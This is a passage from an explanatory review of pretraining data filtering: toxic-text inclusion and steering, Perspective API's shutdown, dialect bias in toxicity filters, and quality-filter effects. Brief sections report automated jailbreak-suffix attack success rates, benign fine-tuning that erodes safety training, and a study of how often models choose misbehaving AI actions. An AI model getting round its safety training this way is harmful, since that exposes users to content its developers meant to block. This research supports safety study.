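Li and colleagues found that toxicity recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. They tested it on ToxiGen without fine-tuning, by prompting models with four solved examples and a yes-or-no question, so the effect isn't confined to fine-tuned models. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

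### What changed inside the model

Li and colleagues expected toxic text to help because of how networks store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it has to represent far more concepts than that space has dimensions. Some directions must therefore overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

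$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a line with one of them. The researchers first studied this in a toy model that had to learn 12 patterns with only 4 dimensions to store them in. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

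By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in almost the same way as some unrelated concept. Suppressing toxicity inside the model would then suppress the other concept too.

In the real models, they looked for this by training a probe on each of the 384 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) to predict whether a ToxiGen text is toxic. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none, but more heads had high accuracy, and those heads matter for the next step. Because they measured accuracy rather than entanglement, the result is consistent with the toy model but doesn't confirm its mechanism.

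### More toxic alone, less toxic when steered

Li and colleagues then tried steering, which changes a model's output without further training. While the model was writing, they pushed the activations of 30 attention heads away from the direction associated with toxicity, at one of three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful. Perspective scored the outputs from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan text and includes the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when the correction damages the model.

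| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
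| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The first row is expected, because a model trained on 4chan writes more like 4chan. Every other row favours the model trained on toxic text. If the toy model is a good guide, that model had a cleaner internal direction for toxicity. Pushing the model along that direction removed more toxicity.

The comparison favours the 4chan model a little less than it seems to, because steering of the same strength damaged that model more. At the strongest setting its loss was 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 without steering. It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) gave 8.19 on ToxiGen, and strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) gave 19.82, so the 4chan model is far ahead. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two settings gave 14.28 and 13.33, so the 4chan model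 loses its advantage. With weak steering, it is ahead on both tests. The toxicity probes used ToxiGen texts, which may partly explain why the gains are larger on that test.

Steering worked best at 10% 4chan text. At higher shares, steered toxicity rose but stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues found a similar curve with more common methods. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with the better one marked, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 for the clean model to 27.45 at 10% and 26.88 at 15%, then rose to 29.34 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations followed the same curve but hardly helped, with a score of 39.27 for the clean model and 37.45 at best. They recommend that developers find the right share by experiment, since the 10% figure comes from one small model and one very toxic source.

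They also attacked the models with an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test had 200 prompts, so the 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Perspective API and what the results owe to it

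All the toxic-generation figures above and the filters in the first experiment depend on Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

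Once Perspective API shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat these experiments exactly, and repeating them is already difficult. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark changed. The paper also notes that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its documentation, so a developer who submitted whole web pages would have scored each one on its opening alone.

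A threshold therefore means little outside the study that used it. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher, but in the Pretrainer's Guide, by Longpre and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4. Part of the gap probably arose because Longpre and colleagues had left in the documents that the word list removes. They also seem to report percentages of tokens, while Welbl and colleagues counted documents. Longpre and colleagues' word-list run kept 78.6% of C4, and Dodge and colleagues had found that the list keeps 79% of the tokens but 92% of the documents. Changes to Perspective between the two studies may account for some of the rest.

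Longpre and colleagues ran most of their filtering and evaluation within a short period, so comparisons within their study are safer than comparisons with other studies. A more serious problem is that they used Perspective both to choose which text to remove and to grade what the models wrote. If Perspective wrongly rates some harmless way of speaking as toxic, the filter removes it, the model stops producing it, and the grade improves. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular. The problem affects the generation columns of the first table but not the identification columns, because the labels in those tests come from other sources. The finding that filtering weakens recognition is therefore better supported than the size of the reduction in toxic writing.

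Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare a replacement with the original. The archive has no scores for new text, such as the output of a new model. The most common open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it shares Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.

### Filter at the source, or correct the model later?

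Both sides of this dispute start from the observation that training after pretraining tends to hide what a model has learned rather than remove it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, conclude that developers must deal with toxicity in the data, since later methods can't fully suppress it and may harm text quality. Li and colleagues argue that if the knowledge will survive anyway, developers should instead make it strong and distinct, so that the model can recognise its own toxic output and corrections can hit the right target.

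Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree with the first view but found that filtering alone raised attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. They gave web text a safety score from 0 (harmless) upwards and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. Before measuring attack success, they gave each model the usual safety fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, which tends to undo safety training even though the problems are harmless.

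| Training text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of mildly unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on the harmful text | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues explain the second row by arguing that a model which has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This fits the results on recognition, but the experiment can't establish it. The model trained only on the safest text also had less text to learn from, and less varied text, and the table has no row for random removal. Attack success also doesn't measure recognition, since a model might identify a request as harmful and still comply.

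A similar pattern appears with text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* reports how often models chose a badly behaved course of action for an AI over a well-behaved one. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the share of bad choices from 45% to 31%, while leaving it in and adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Adding stories of badly behaved AIs instead raised it to 51%. Yet after the later training stages, the model trained on these stories behaved better than the unfiltered baseline, and the paper suggests that the 4chan result may have the same cause. Other ways of adding such stories did leave a lasting increase in bad choices, so exposure to bad examples doesn't reliably make a model easier to correct.

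Whether to filter depends largely on who controls the model after training. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep its corrections in place, and the 4chan experiment suggests that leaving some toxic text in the training data may make the product less toxic. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can switch the steering off and get the model in the first row of the steering table, which has a toxicity of 49.50, against 41.40 for the clean one. Users can't switch off a filter this way, although they could still teach the model toxic text by fine-tuning. If a model will moderate a forum, how politely it writes hardly matters, so filtering isn't worth even a small loss in its ability to recognise toxicity.

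Rewriting toxic text is an attempt to avoid choosing between removing it and keeping it. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn unsafe web pages into explanations with context. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Shao and colleagues stay closer to the original text. They ask a model to rephrase a toxic passage, and use a second model, trained on hate speech, to detect and suppress words that it favours. From several attempts, they choose the one that best combines low toxicity with the original meaning. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the rewritten text, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

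That experiment is weaker evidence about filtering at the source than its aim suggests, because Shao and colleagues used cleaner data to correct GPT2-XL after it had already been pretrained on ordinary web text. Their measures cover toxic writing, fluency and general knowledge, but not the ability to recognise toxicity. Rewriting may not preserve that ability. The conversation about the postcard teaches that lynching was cruel, but a moderator also has to know what a post celebrating lynching looks like, and the rewriting removes that information.

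Developers can also mark toxic text instead of removing it. Maini and colleagues kept unsafe passages in the training data and scattered a special warning marker through them, at 5% of the positions. When the model writes, a search procedure drops the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Together with their other measures, this reduced attack success to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they added the marker only during fine-tuning. Attack success doesn't measure how well a model recognises toxicity, but a model trained this way should be better able to recognise it than one trained on filtered or rewritten text, because it has seen toxic text labelled as toxic.

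## Does toxicity filtering harm minority dialects and text about minorities?

Toxicity filtering probably makes models worse at handling minority dialects and text about minorities, but the direct evidence comes from a single experiment published in 2021. Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text tested, especially tweets in African-American English (AAE) and sentences about women and ethnic minorities. The experiment didn't include a model trained with the same amount of text removed at random, so it's unclear how much of the extra damage came from which text the filter removed and how much from having less text.

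African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar. For example, "be" in "He be driving" marks a habit. Researchers compare AAE with White-Aligned English (WAE). They usually sort tweets into the two groups with a statistical model, without asking the writers.

### Two studies that are often cited as one

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites two 2021 studies for the finding that "training dataset detoxification leads to the marginalization of minority groups". This accurately describes the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, but it is wrong about *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which did not change a pretraining corpus.

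Xu and colleagues tried four ways of making OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 medium less toxic. The first was to fine-tune it on non-toxic online comments. The second used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal activations as it wrote. The third, GeDi, combined GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth had GPT-2 write ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

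Detoxifying a trained model is easy to confuse with filtering its pretraining data, because fine-tuning on non-toxic comments also uses filtered data, and Welbl and colleagues tested steering and output selection alongside their filtered models. GPT-2 had already learned whatever African American English (AAE) its training text contained, and the later corrections pushed it away from using the dialect. A pretraining filter instead affects how much AAE a model learns.

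Xu and colleagues measured the damage as a rise in perplexity. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim", which correspond to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46. They also compared AAE tweets with WAE versions of the same content, so a difference in topic can't explain a gap between the dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the AAE versions before steering, and almost 400 times higher with GeDi at its strongest setting.

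They then gave the models the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt. Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts, and workers preferred GeDi for relevance half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. A preference rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only large gaps like this one are informative. The correction methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets, which probably caused some of the damage in both dialects.

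### Models trained on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, filtered at three Perspective toxicity thresholds, for the same number of training steps. They measured loss on held-out C4 documents, grouped by toxicity score. In the table, the least toxic documents scored below 0.1 and the most toxic scored 0.5 or higher. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word. The last row is a smaller, 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4.

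| Training text | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic | Loss, most toxic | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| All of C4, smaller model | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter raised loss by 7% on the least toxic text, where perplexity rose from 10 to 12, and by 34% on the most toxic, where it rose from 14 to 34.

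The smaller model was less capable overall, and its loss was higher than the large model's by about the same amount on the least toxic text (0.25) and the most toxic (0.29). The mildest filter removed only 15% of the documents, but it raised loss by 0.03 on the least toxic text and by 0.54 on the most toxic. Having less training text can't explain such an uneven change.

The strictest filter also did general harm, lowering accuracy on LAMBADA below that of the smaller model. However, it removed so much text that a random cut of the same size might have done similar harm. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxicity. The F1 of a simple toxicity classifier trained on its internal representations fell from 0.78 to 0.73, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues later found.

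### Who lost the most?

To compare groups, Welbl and colleagues calculated how much filtering raised the loss on text by or about each group *g*:

$$G_g = L_g(\text{filtered}) - L_g(\text{unfiltered})$$

If filtering raises loss more on AAE than on WAE, it widens the gap between them. Comparing these increases avoids attributing a gap that already existed to the filter.

On BOLD, a set of Wikipedia sentences about people, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women, and more for sentences about African Americans, Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans than for sentences about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European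 Americans. So the filter introduced a bias that the original model didn't have.

The gap before filtering was much larger for dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE (252 against 118). Filtering raised the loss on both, and more on AAE. Unlike the tweets in Xu and colleagues' study, these are not paired, so the two groups may differ in topic as well as dialect.

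The missing random-removal run matters more for dialects than for toxic text, because AAE is rare in C4 and a model may still be learning its basic patterns from the few examples it has. *Data Caricatures* counts about 280,000 C4 documents that are probably in AAE. Randomly removing as much of C4 as the strictest filter did would leave about 60,000 of them. That might worsen predictions for AAE more than for WAE, even though it would remove the same share of both. The results therefore show that toxicity filtering widened the gap, but not that a biased classifier was the reason.

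C4's makers had already applied their word list to the "unfiltered" baseline. *Data Caricatures* gives counts with and without the list. The list cut the number of probable AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a 37% drop, compared with 8% for all documents. Sentences that leave out the verb "to be", such as "He at home", were the most common AAE construction before the list was applied and far less common afterward. Some of the gap between 5.53 and 4.77 may therefore be due to the word list. Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without this list, but they tested question answering and toxicity, not dialects.

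These counts are rough, because the statistical model that labels dialects works less well on web pages than on the tweets it learned from. Native speakers who read a sample of the C4 documents found AAE features in 45% of those the model gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists' names. The word list probably removed some of these too. If such pages contain more listed words than real AAE writing does, the 37% overstates how much real AAE writing was lost.

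### Human raters disagreed with the classifier

Perspective scores also showed a larger remaining gap between the dialects than human ratings did. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in each dialect as prompts and measured the toxicity of the continuations. The automatic figures below are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The human figures are average toxicity ratings from 0 to 1 for 100 continuations per cell, with standard errors.

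| Model | AAE, automatic | WAE, automatic | AAE, human | WAE, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of C4 | 72% | 59% | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Trained at threshold 0.05 | 22% | 14% | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Perspective scored text generated from AAE prompts as more toxic, both before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference either time. With only 100 continuations per cell, they could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings don't support the larger gap in Perspective's scores. Nobody told the raters which dialect a prompt was in or explained that some groups use reclaimed slurs harmlessly. That would tend to make them overrate the toxicity of AAE, so it probably didn't hide a real gap.

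Filtering reduced toxicity overall according to both human ratings and Perspective scores. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic when the model had been filtered strictly or corrected in several ways, and most of the high scores for those models were false alarms.

Many of these false alarms involved identity words. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The filter had removed much of the model's insulting output, so mistakes made up a larger share of what the classifier still flagged. A developer who kept lowering the automatic score would increasingly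 be training the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

### From a biased label to a weaker model

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE may mistake harmless AAE for abuse. Many real insults are aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" appear unusually often in comments that people correctly label toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate toxicity with certain groups.

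In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on 86,000 tweets that annotators had labelled without seeing who wrote them or what they were replying to. The classifier was right 94% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority in neutral terms and about 65% of harmless tweets that contained swear words. People often swear to show friendship or emphasis, so a classifier that relies on swear words will make many mistakes on casual speech.

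Perspective shows a similar pattern on dialects. Welbl and colleagues found that it gave AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.36 and WAE tweets 0.26. It scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets. The two groups contained different tweets, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong.

A filter then removes text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. All three thresholds used on C4 are below the average score of a tweet in either dialect, and far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues describe as advisable for moderating a forum. They point out that Perspective's developers focused their bias corrections on high scores, so those corrections may not help a filter that discards text with a score of 0.1.

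Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked what four pretraining filters would discard from a sample of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A separate list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary about transgender people. These figures exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure how often filters remove ordinary sentences about either group.

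Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower. The students agreed on 85% of decisions, but much of that agreement could be chance, since both wanted to keep nearly everything.

Finally, a model trained on the remaining text has seen fewer harmless examples of AAE and of sentences about minorities. It predicts such text less well, and if it also writes less of it, AAE speakers may have to switch to WAE to get useful answers. This last step has the weakest support. The labels, the classifiers and the discarded text have each been studied directly, but only Welbl and colleagues trained models on filtered text, and they didn't compare them with a model trained after removing text at random.

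If the explanation is right, better labels should help more than repairs to a finished classifier, and Zhou and colleagues found evidence for this. They tried several methods of making a classifier ignore dialect and identity words, but the resulting classifiers still disproportionately flagged AAE. They then had GPT-3 translate supposedly toxic AAE tweets into WAE. If the classifier judged a translation harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as harmless. A new classifier trained on these labels was less biased. They present this as a proof of concept, because the method depends on the quality of the translations.

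### Are quality filters to blame instead?

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a study of queer slang, gives reason to doubt that toxicity filters cause most of the damage. It collected 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, containing more than 500 slang terms. Annotators judged every sentence harmless. Queer slang overlaps with AAE because African-American drag and transgender communities coined terms such as "slay" and "shade".

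They tested a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma, an open corpus whose makers used both toxicity and quality classifiers. For each slang term with at least ten sentences, they compared the classifiers' average scores for its sentences with how well the model predicted them. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower is better.

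If toxicity filtering had removed queer slang from the training data, the terms with the highest toxicity scores should have been the hardest to predict. Veloso and colleagues found no significant relationship between toxicity scores and difficulty of prediction, but terms with low quality scores were harder to predict. (They write at one point that filtering low-quality examples leads to lower bits per byte, but the negative correlation they report implies the opposite.) They conclude that toxicity classifiers did not cause the poor coverage of queer slang and that quality filters might have.

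The result counts against the simplest version of the mechanism, but it is only a correlation across terms in one model, and no one trained a model without either filter. Quality classifiers tend to give higher scores to text that resembles edited standard English. A short Reddit sentence full of slang will therefore get a low quality score, and a model will predict it poorly for the same reason, whether or not a filter removed similar text.

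Dolma's toxicity classifier is also a poor test of how much harm toxicity filters can do, because it flags too little text to remove much slang by mistake. It rated only 7.8% of the harmless slang sentences as toxic, while another classifier, HateBERT, rated 31.2% of them toxic. In a separate test on 790 sentences, half of them harmful, Dolma's classifier caught only 29% of the harmful ones. The strictest filter on C4 removed 78% of all documents, so it could have done damage that Dolma's did not.

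Both explanations can be true, because a corpus can lose AAE to a strict toxicity filter and then lose more to a quality filter. *Data Caricatures* reports that most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters it examined were more likely to keep WAE text than AAE text.

Veloso and colleagues also trained OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, further on 80% of their sentences, about 2,700 of them. One pass reduced its bits per byte on queer slang from 1.61 to 1.34. This suggests that a small amount of relevant text can repair some of the damage, as an add-back run might. But they did not train a comparison model on 2,700 ordinary Reddit sentences, so some of the gain may have come from learning the style of short, informal posts.

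Adding back all the filtered text that mentions a group might do harm. Across models trained on 25 different corpora, those that predicted queer slang better tended to score worse on a test of bias against queer people, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that much of the web text containing such slang is hostile or written by outsiders. The model given the researchers' harmless sentences became less biased as well as better at slang, which fits that suspicion. *Data Caricatures* also reports that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, and that some of the others are song lyrics or posts by companies copying the dialect for marketing.

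### Little evidence since 2021

Few, if any, researchers seem to have repeated the 2021 dialect experiment in 2025 or 2026. Recent work mostly audits filters or corpora. Stranisci and colleagues trained no models, and *Data Caricatures* examines AAE in training data as a possible source of bias but does not measure bias in trained models.

Veloso and colleagues' comparison of models trained on 25 corpora comes closest to answering this question. The models all did worse on slang from African-American and Latine communities than on slang with no particular ethnic association. Corpora that included a mix of Common Crawl text generally gave better results on queer slang than those that included FineWeb. But the corpora differ in their sources and in several filters, so the comparison can't show which filter was responsible.

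A direct test would compare a toxicity filter and a quality filter, each with its own matched random removal. It would use C4 without its word list, or another corpus that hasn't already had AAE filtered out. Researchers could then calculate *G* for paired AAE and WAE sentences. If a filter widened the gap more than its random control did, the extra widening would come from which text the filter removed.

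## What do quality filters remove?

Quality filters mostly remove advertising, boilerplate and lists, but they can also remove good text that doesn't resemble their reference set. Models trained on the remaining text usually score higher on exam-style questions, while other skills improve less or decline.

Quality filters often do remove poor text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) compares high-scoring and low-scoring parts of FineWeb and finds more article-style prose in the high-scoring part, and more templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments of advertisements in the low-scoring part. In C4, Longpre and colleagues found that documents rated high quality were longer and named more people, but contained fewer email addresses, street addresses and phone numbers.

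### From a reference set to a score

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually build such a filter. They take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the web crawl, and convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. They score each page by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the reference set, and keep the top-scoring share of the crawl.

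If *p*ref(*x*) is how common a kind of page *x* is in the reference set, and *p*web(*x*) is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

In an invented example, encyclopaedia articles make up 40% of the reference set and 4% of the web, so they score 0.91. News reports make up 30% of both and score 0.5. Physics lecture notes make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, so they score 0.99. Shop listings, which the reference set lacks, score 0. The lecture notes score highest, despite their small share of the reference set, because they are 100 times rarer on the web.

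The classifier has no definition of good writing, so it uses any feature that separates the two groups. Nait Saada and colleagues tested several reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of questions with answers written by GPT models. Its documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages high scores. One attempt to correct the lengths of the training examples did not remove this bias, but a later one did.

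### Question answering after quality filtering

Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that scores documents from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality) based only on which words they contain. Its reference set was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They removed the C4 documents that scored above each of four thresholds and trained a model on each resulting version, using the same fine-tuning and question-answering tests as in their toxicity experiments. The table shows the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

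| Filter | C4 kept | Average | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops the best-rated text) | 73% | −3.1 | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −6.4 |
| Threshold 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +6.1 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
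| Threshold 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.2 |

(Contrast sets are existing questions that researchers edited by hand to make them harder.)

Removing the lowest-rated 9% of the text helped most, and even the model trained on less than half of C4 did slightly better on average than the unfiltered baseline. The experiments did not include a model trained after random removal. But removing text at random would be unlikely to improve a model, so the gains probably came from which text the filter removed.

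Results for single subjects are much noisier. When Longpre and colleagues removed the Pile's social sources, about 1% of its text, scores in some subjects changed by as much as 3.7%. The 2.2% loss on Books at the mildest threshold is within that range, but the loss at the strictest was 6.7%. All four filtered models also did worse on Books, while the model trained with the inverse filter did better, so the decline is probably real. However, the Books category contains only one dataset, NarrativeQA, so the decline may be specific to that test.

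Quality filtering improved results on academic and biomedical questions even though research papers scored low on quality. Longpre and colleagues measured those scores on the Pile, which has large collections of papers, but they report quality-filtered models only for C4, which is made of web pages. The questions also have little to do with research papers. Both categories include a set of textbook questions and the two ARC sets, which are school science exams. The filter keeps well-edited web pages that explain science to the public, and these could help a model answer such questions.

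The academic gain may also be partly luck. It was 6.4% at the mildest threshold, 0.975, but −0.3% at the next, which removed only another 7% of the text. The model trained at 0.975 did unusually well in nearly every category, as one would expect from a lucky training run. Scores on biomedical questions rose at every threshold, which is better evidence that filtering helps.

### Does quality filtering help a model recognise toxicity?

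Longpre and colleagues state in one caption that quality filtering improves toxicity identification, and in another that it makes it worse. The second caption is wrong, because the scores in its table show an improvement. Relative to the unfiltered baseline, identification changed by −0.1% at the mildest threshold, then by +1.1%, +1.2% and +1.8% as the filter became stricter.

Most of the improvement was on DynaHate, the set of texts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier. At the strictest threshold, scores rose from 87.4 to 89.9 on DynaHate round 3 and from 83.5 to 86.6 on round 4, but by less than half a point on the other two tests.

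The paper also gives two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, one in the toxicity filter table and one in the quality filter table. They differ by 1.9 points on one test and 1.6 on another, probably because the team tested the model twice, but the averages differ by only about 0.1 points. Using the other set as the baseline lowers the gain at the strictest threshold from 1.8% to 1.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

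Quality filtering thus improved recognition of toxic text, whereas toxicity filtering lowered it by up to 5.2%. Quality filtering also made models write more toxic text, by 7% to 11% depending on the threshold. The inverse quality filter increased toxic writing too, by 9.7%, so the amount of high-quality text can't be the whole explanation.

### Better scores without better imitation

If a quality filter works by making the training text more like the reference set, a model trained on the filtered text should also predict the reference set better. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with filters built from several reference sets, including a set of mathematical web pages, OpenOrca, and KnowledgePile (a collection of knowledge-rich web text). They applied each filter to RedPajama-V2 and kept different shares of it, always leaving enough text that no model had to repeat any. For the main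 comparison, they trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each, and for other tests they used models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The unfiltered baseline trained on the same number of tokens, so it also controlled for the amount of training text.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier of the two sets of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was the mathematical filter, which hurt accuracy when it kept too little text, perhaps because the remaining text was too specialised. As the filter became stricter, loss on the reference set fell at first, then rose. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than the unfiltered baseline did, even though they answered more science questions correctly.

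In the invented example, a mild filter that removes only the shop listings brings the training text closer to the reference set. A filter that keeps only pages scoring above 0.95 leaves only physics notes, and a model trained on those will be poor at predicting the encyclopaedia articles and news reports that make up 70% of the reference set.

To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily reduced the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply increased it on the lowest-scoring part. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring part alone improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. This suggests that the part of the reference set least like the web is also the most useful for these tests. In their ICML 2026 summary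 of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, they write that the filter "unintentionally removes parts of the reference dataset it was designed to imitate".

Another method picks web pages so that their mix of topics matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the matched pages predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filtered pages, but scored lower on benchmarks. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, matching improved both. Imitating a reference set therefore improves a test score when the reference set closely resembles the test.

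Nait Saada and colleagues claim that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set. Reference sets are normally too small to train on, so they made a large substitute from the top 20% of the crawl, as ranked by an OpenOrca filter. A model trained on this substitute reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the substitute as the reference set for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of the text it selected reached 53.8%. Because the substitute was already filtered web text, the experiment mainly shows that two rounds of filtering with a strict cut-off beat one round with a loose cut-off. It doesn't show that filtered web text would beat a large collection of carefully chosen documents.

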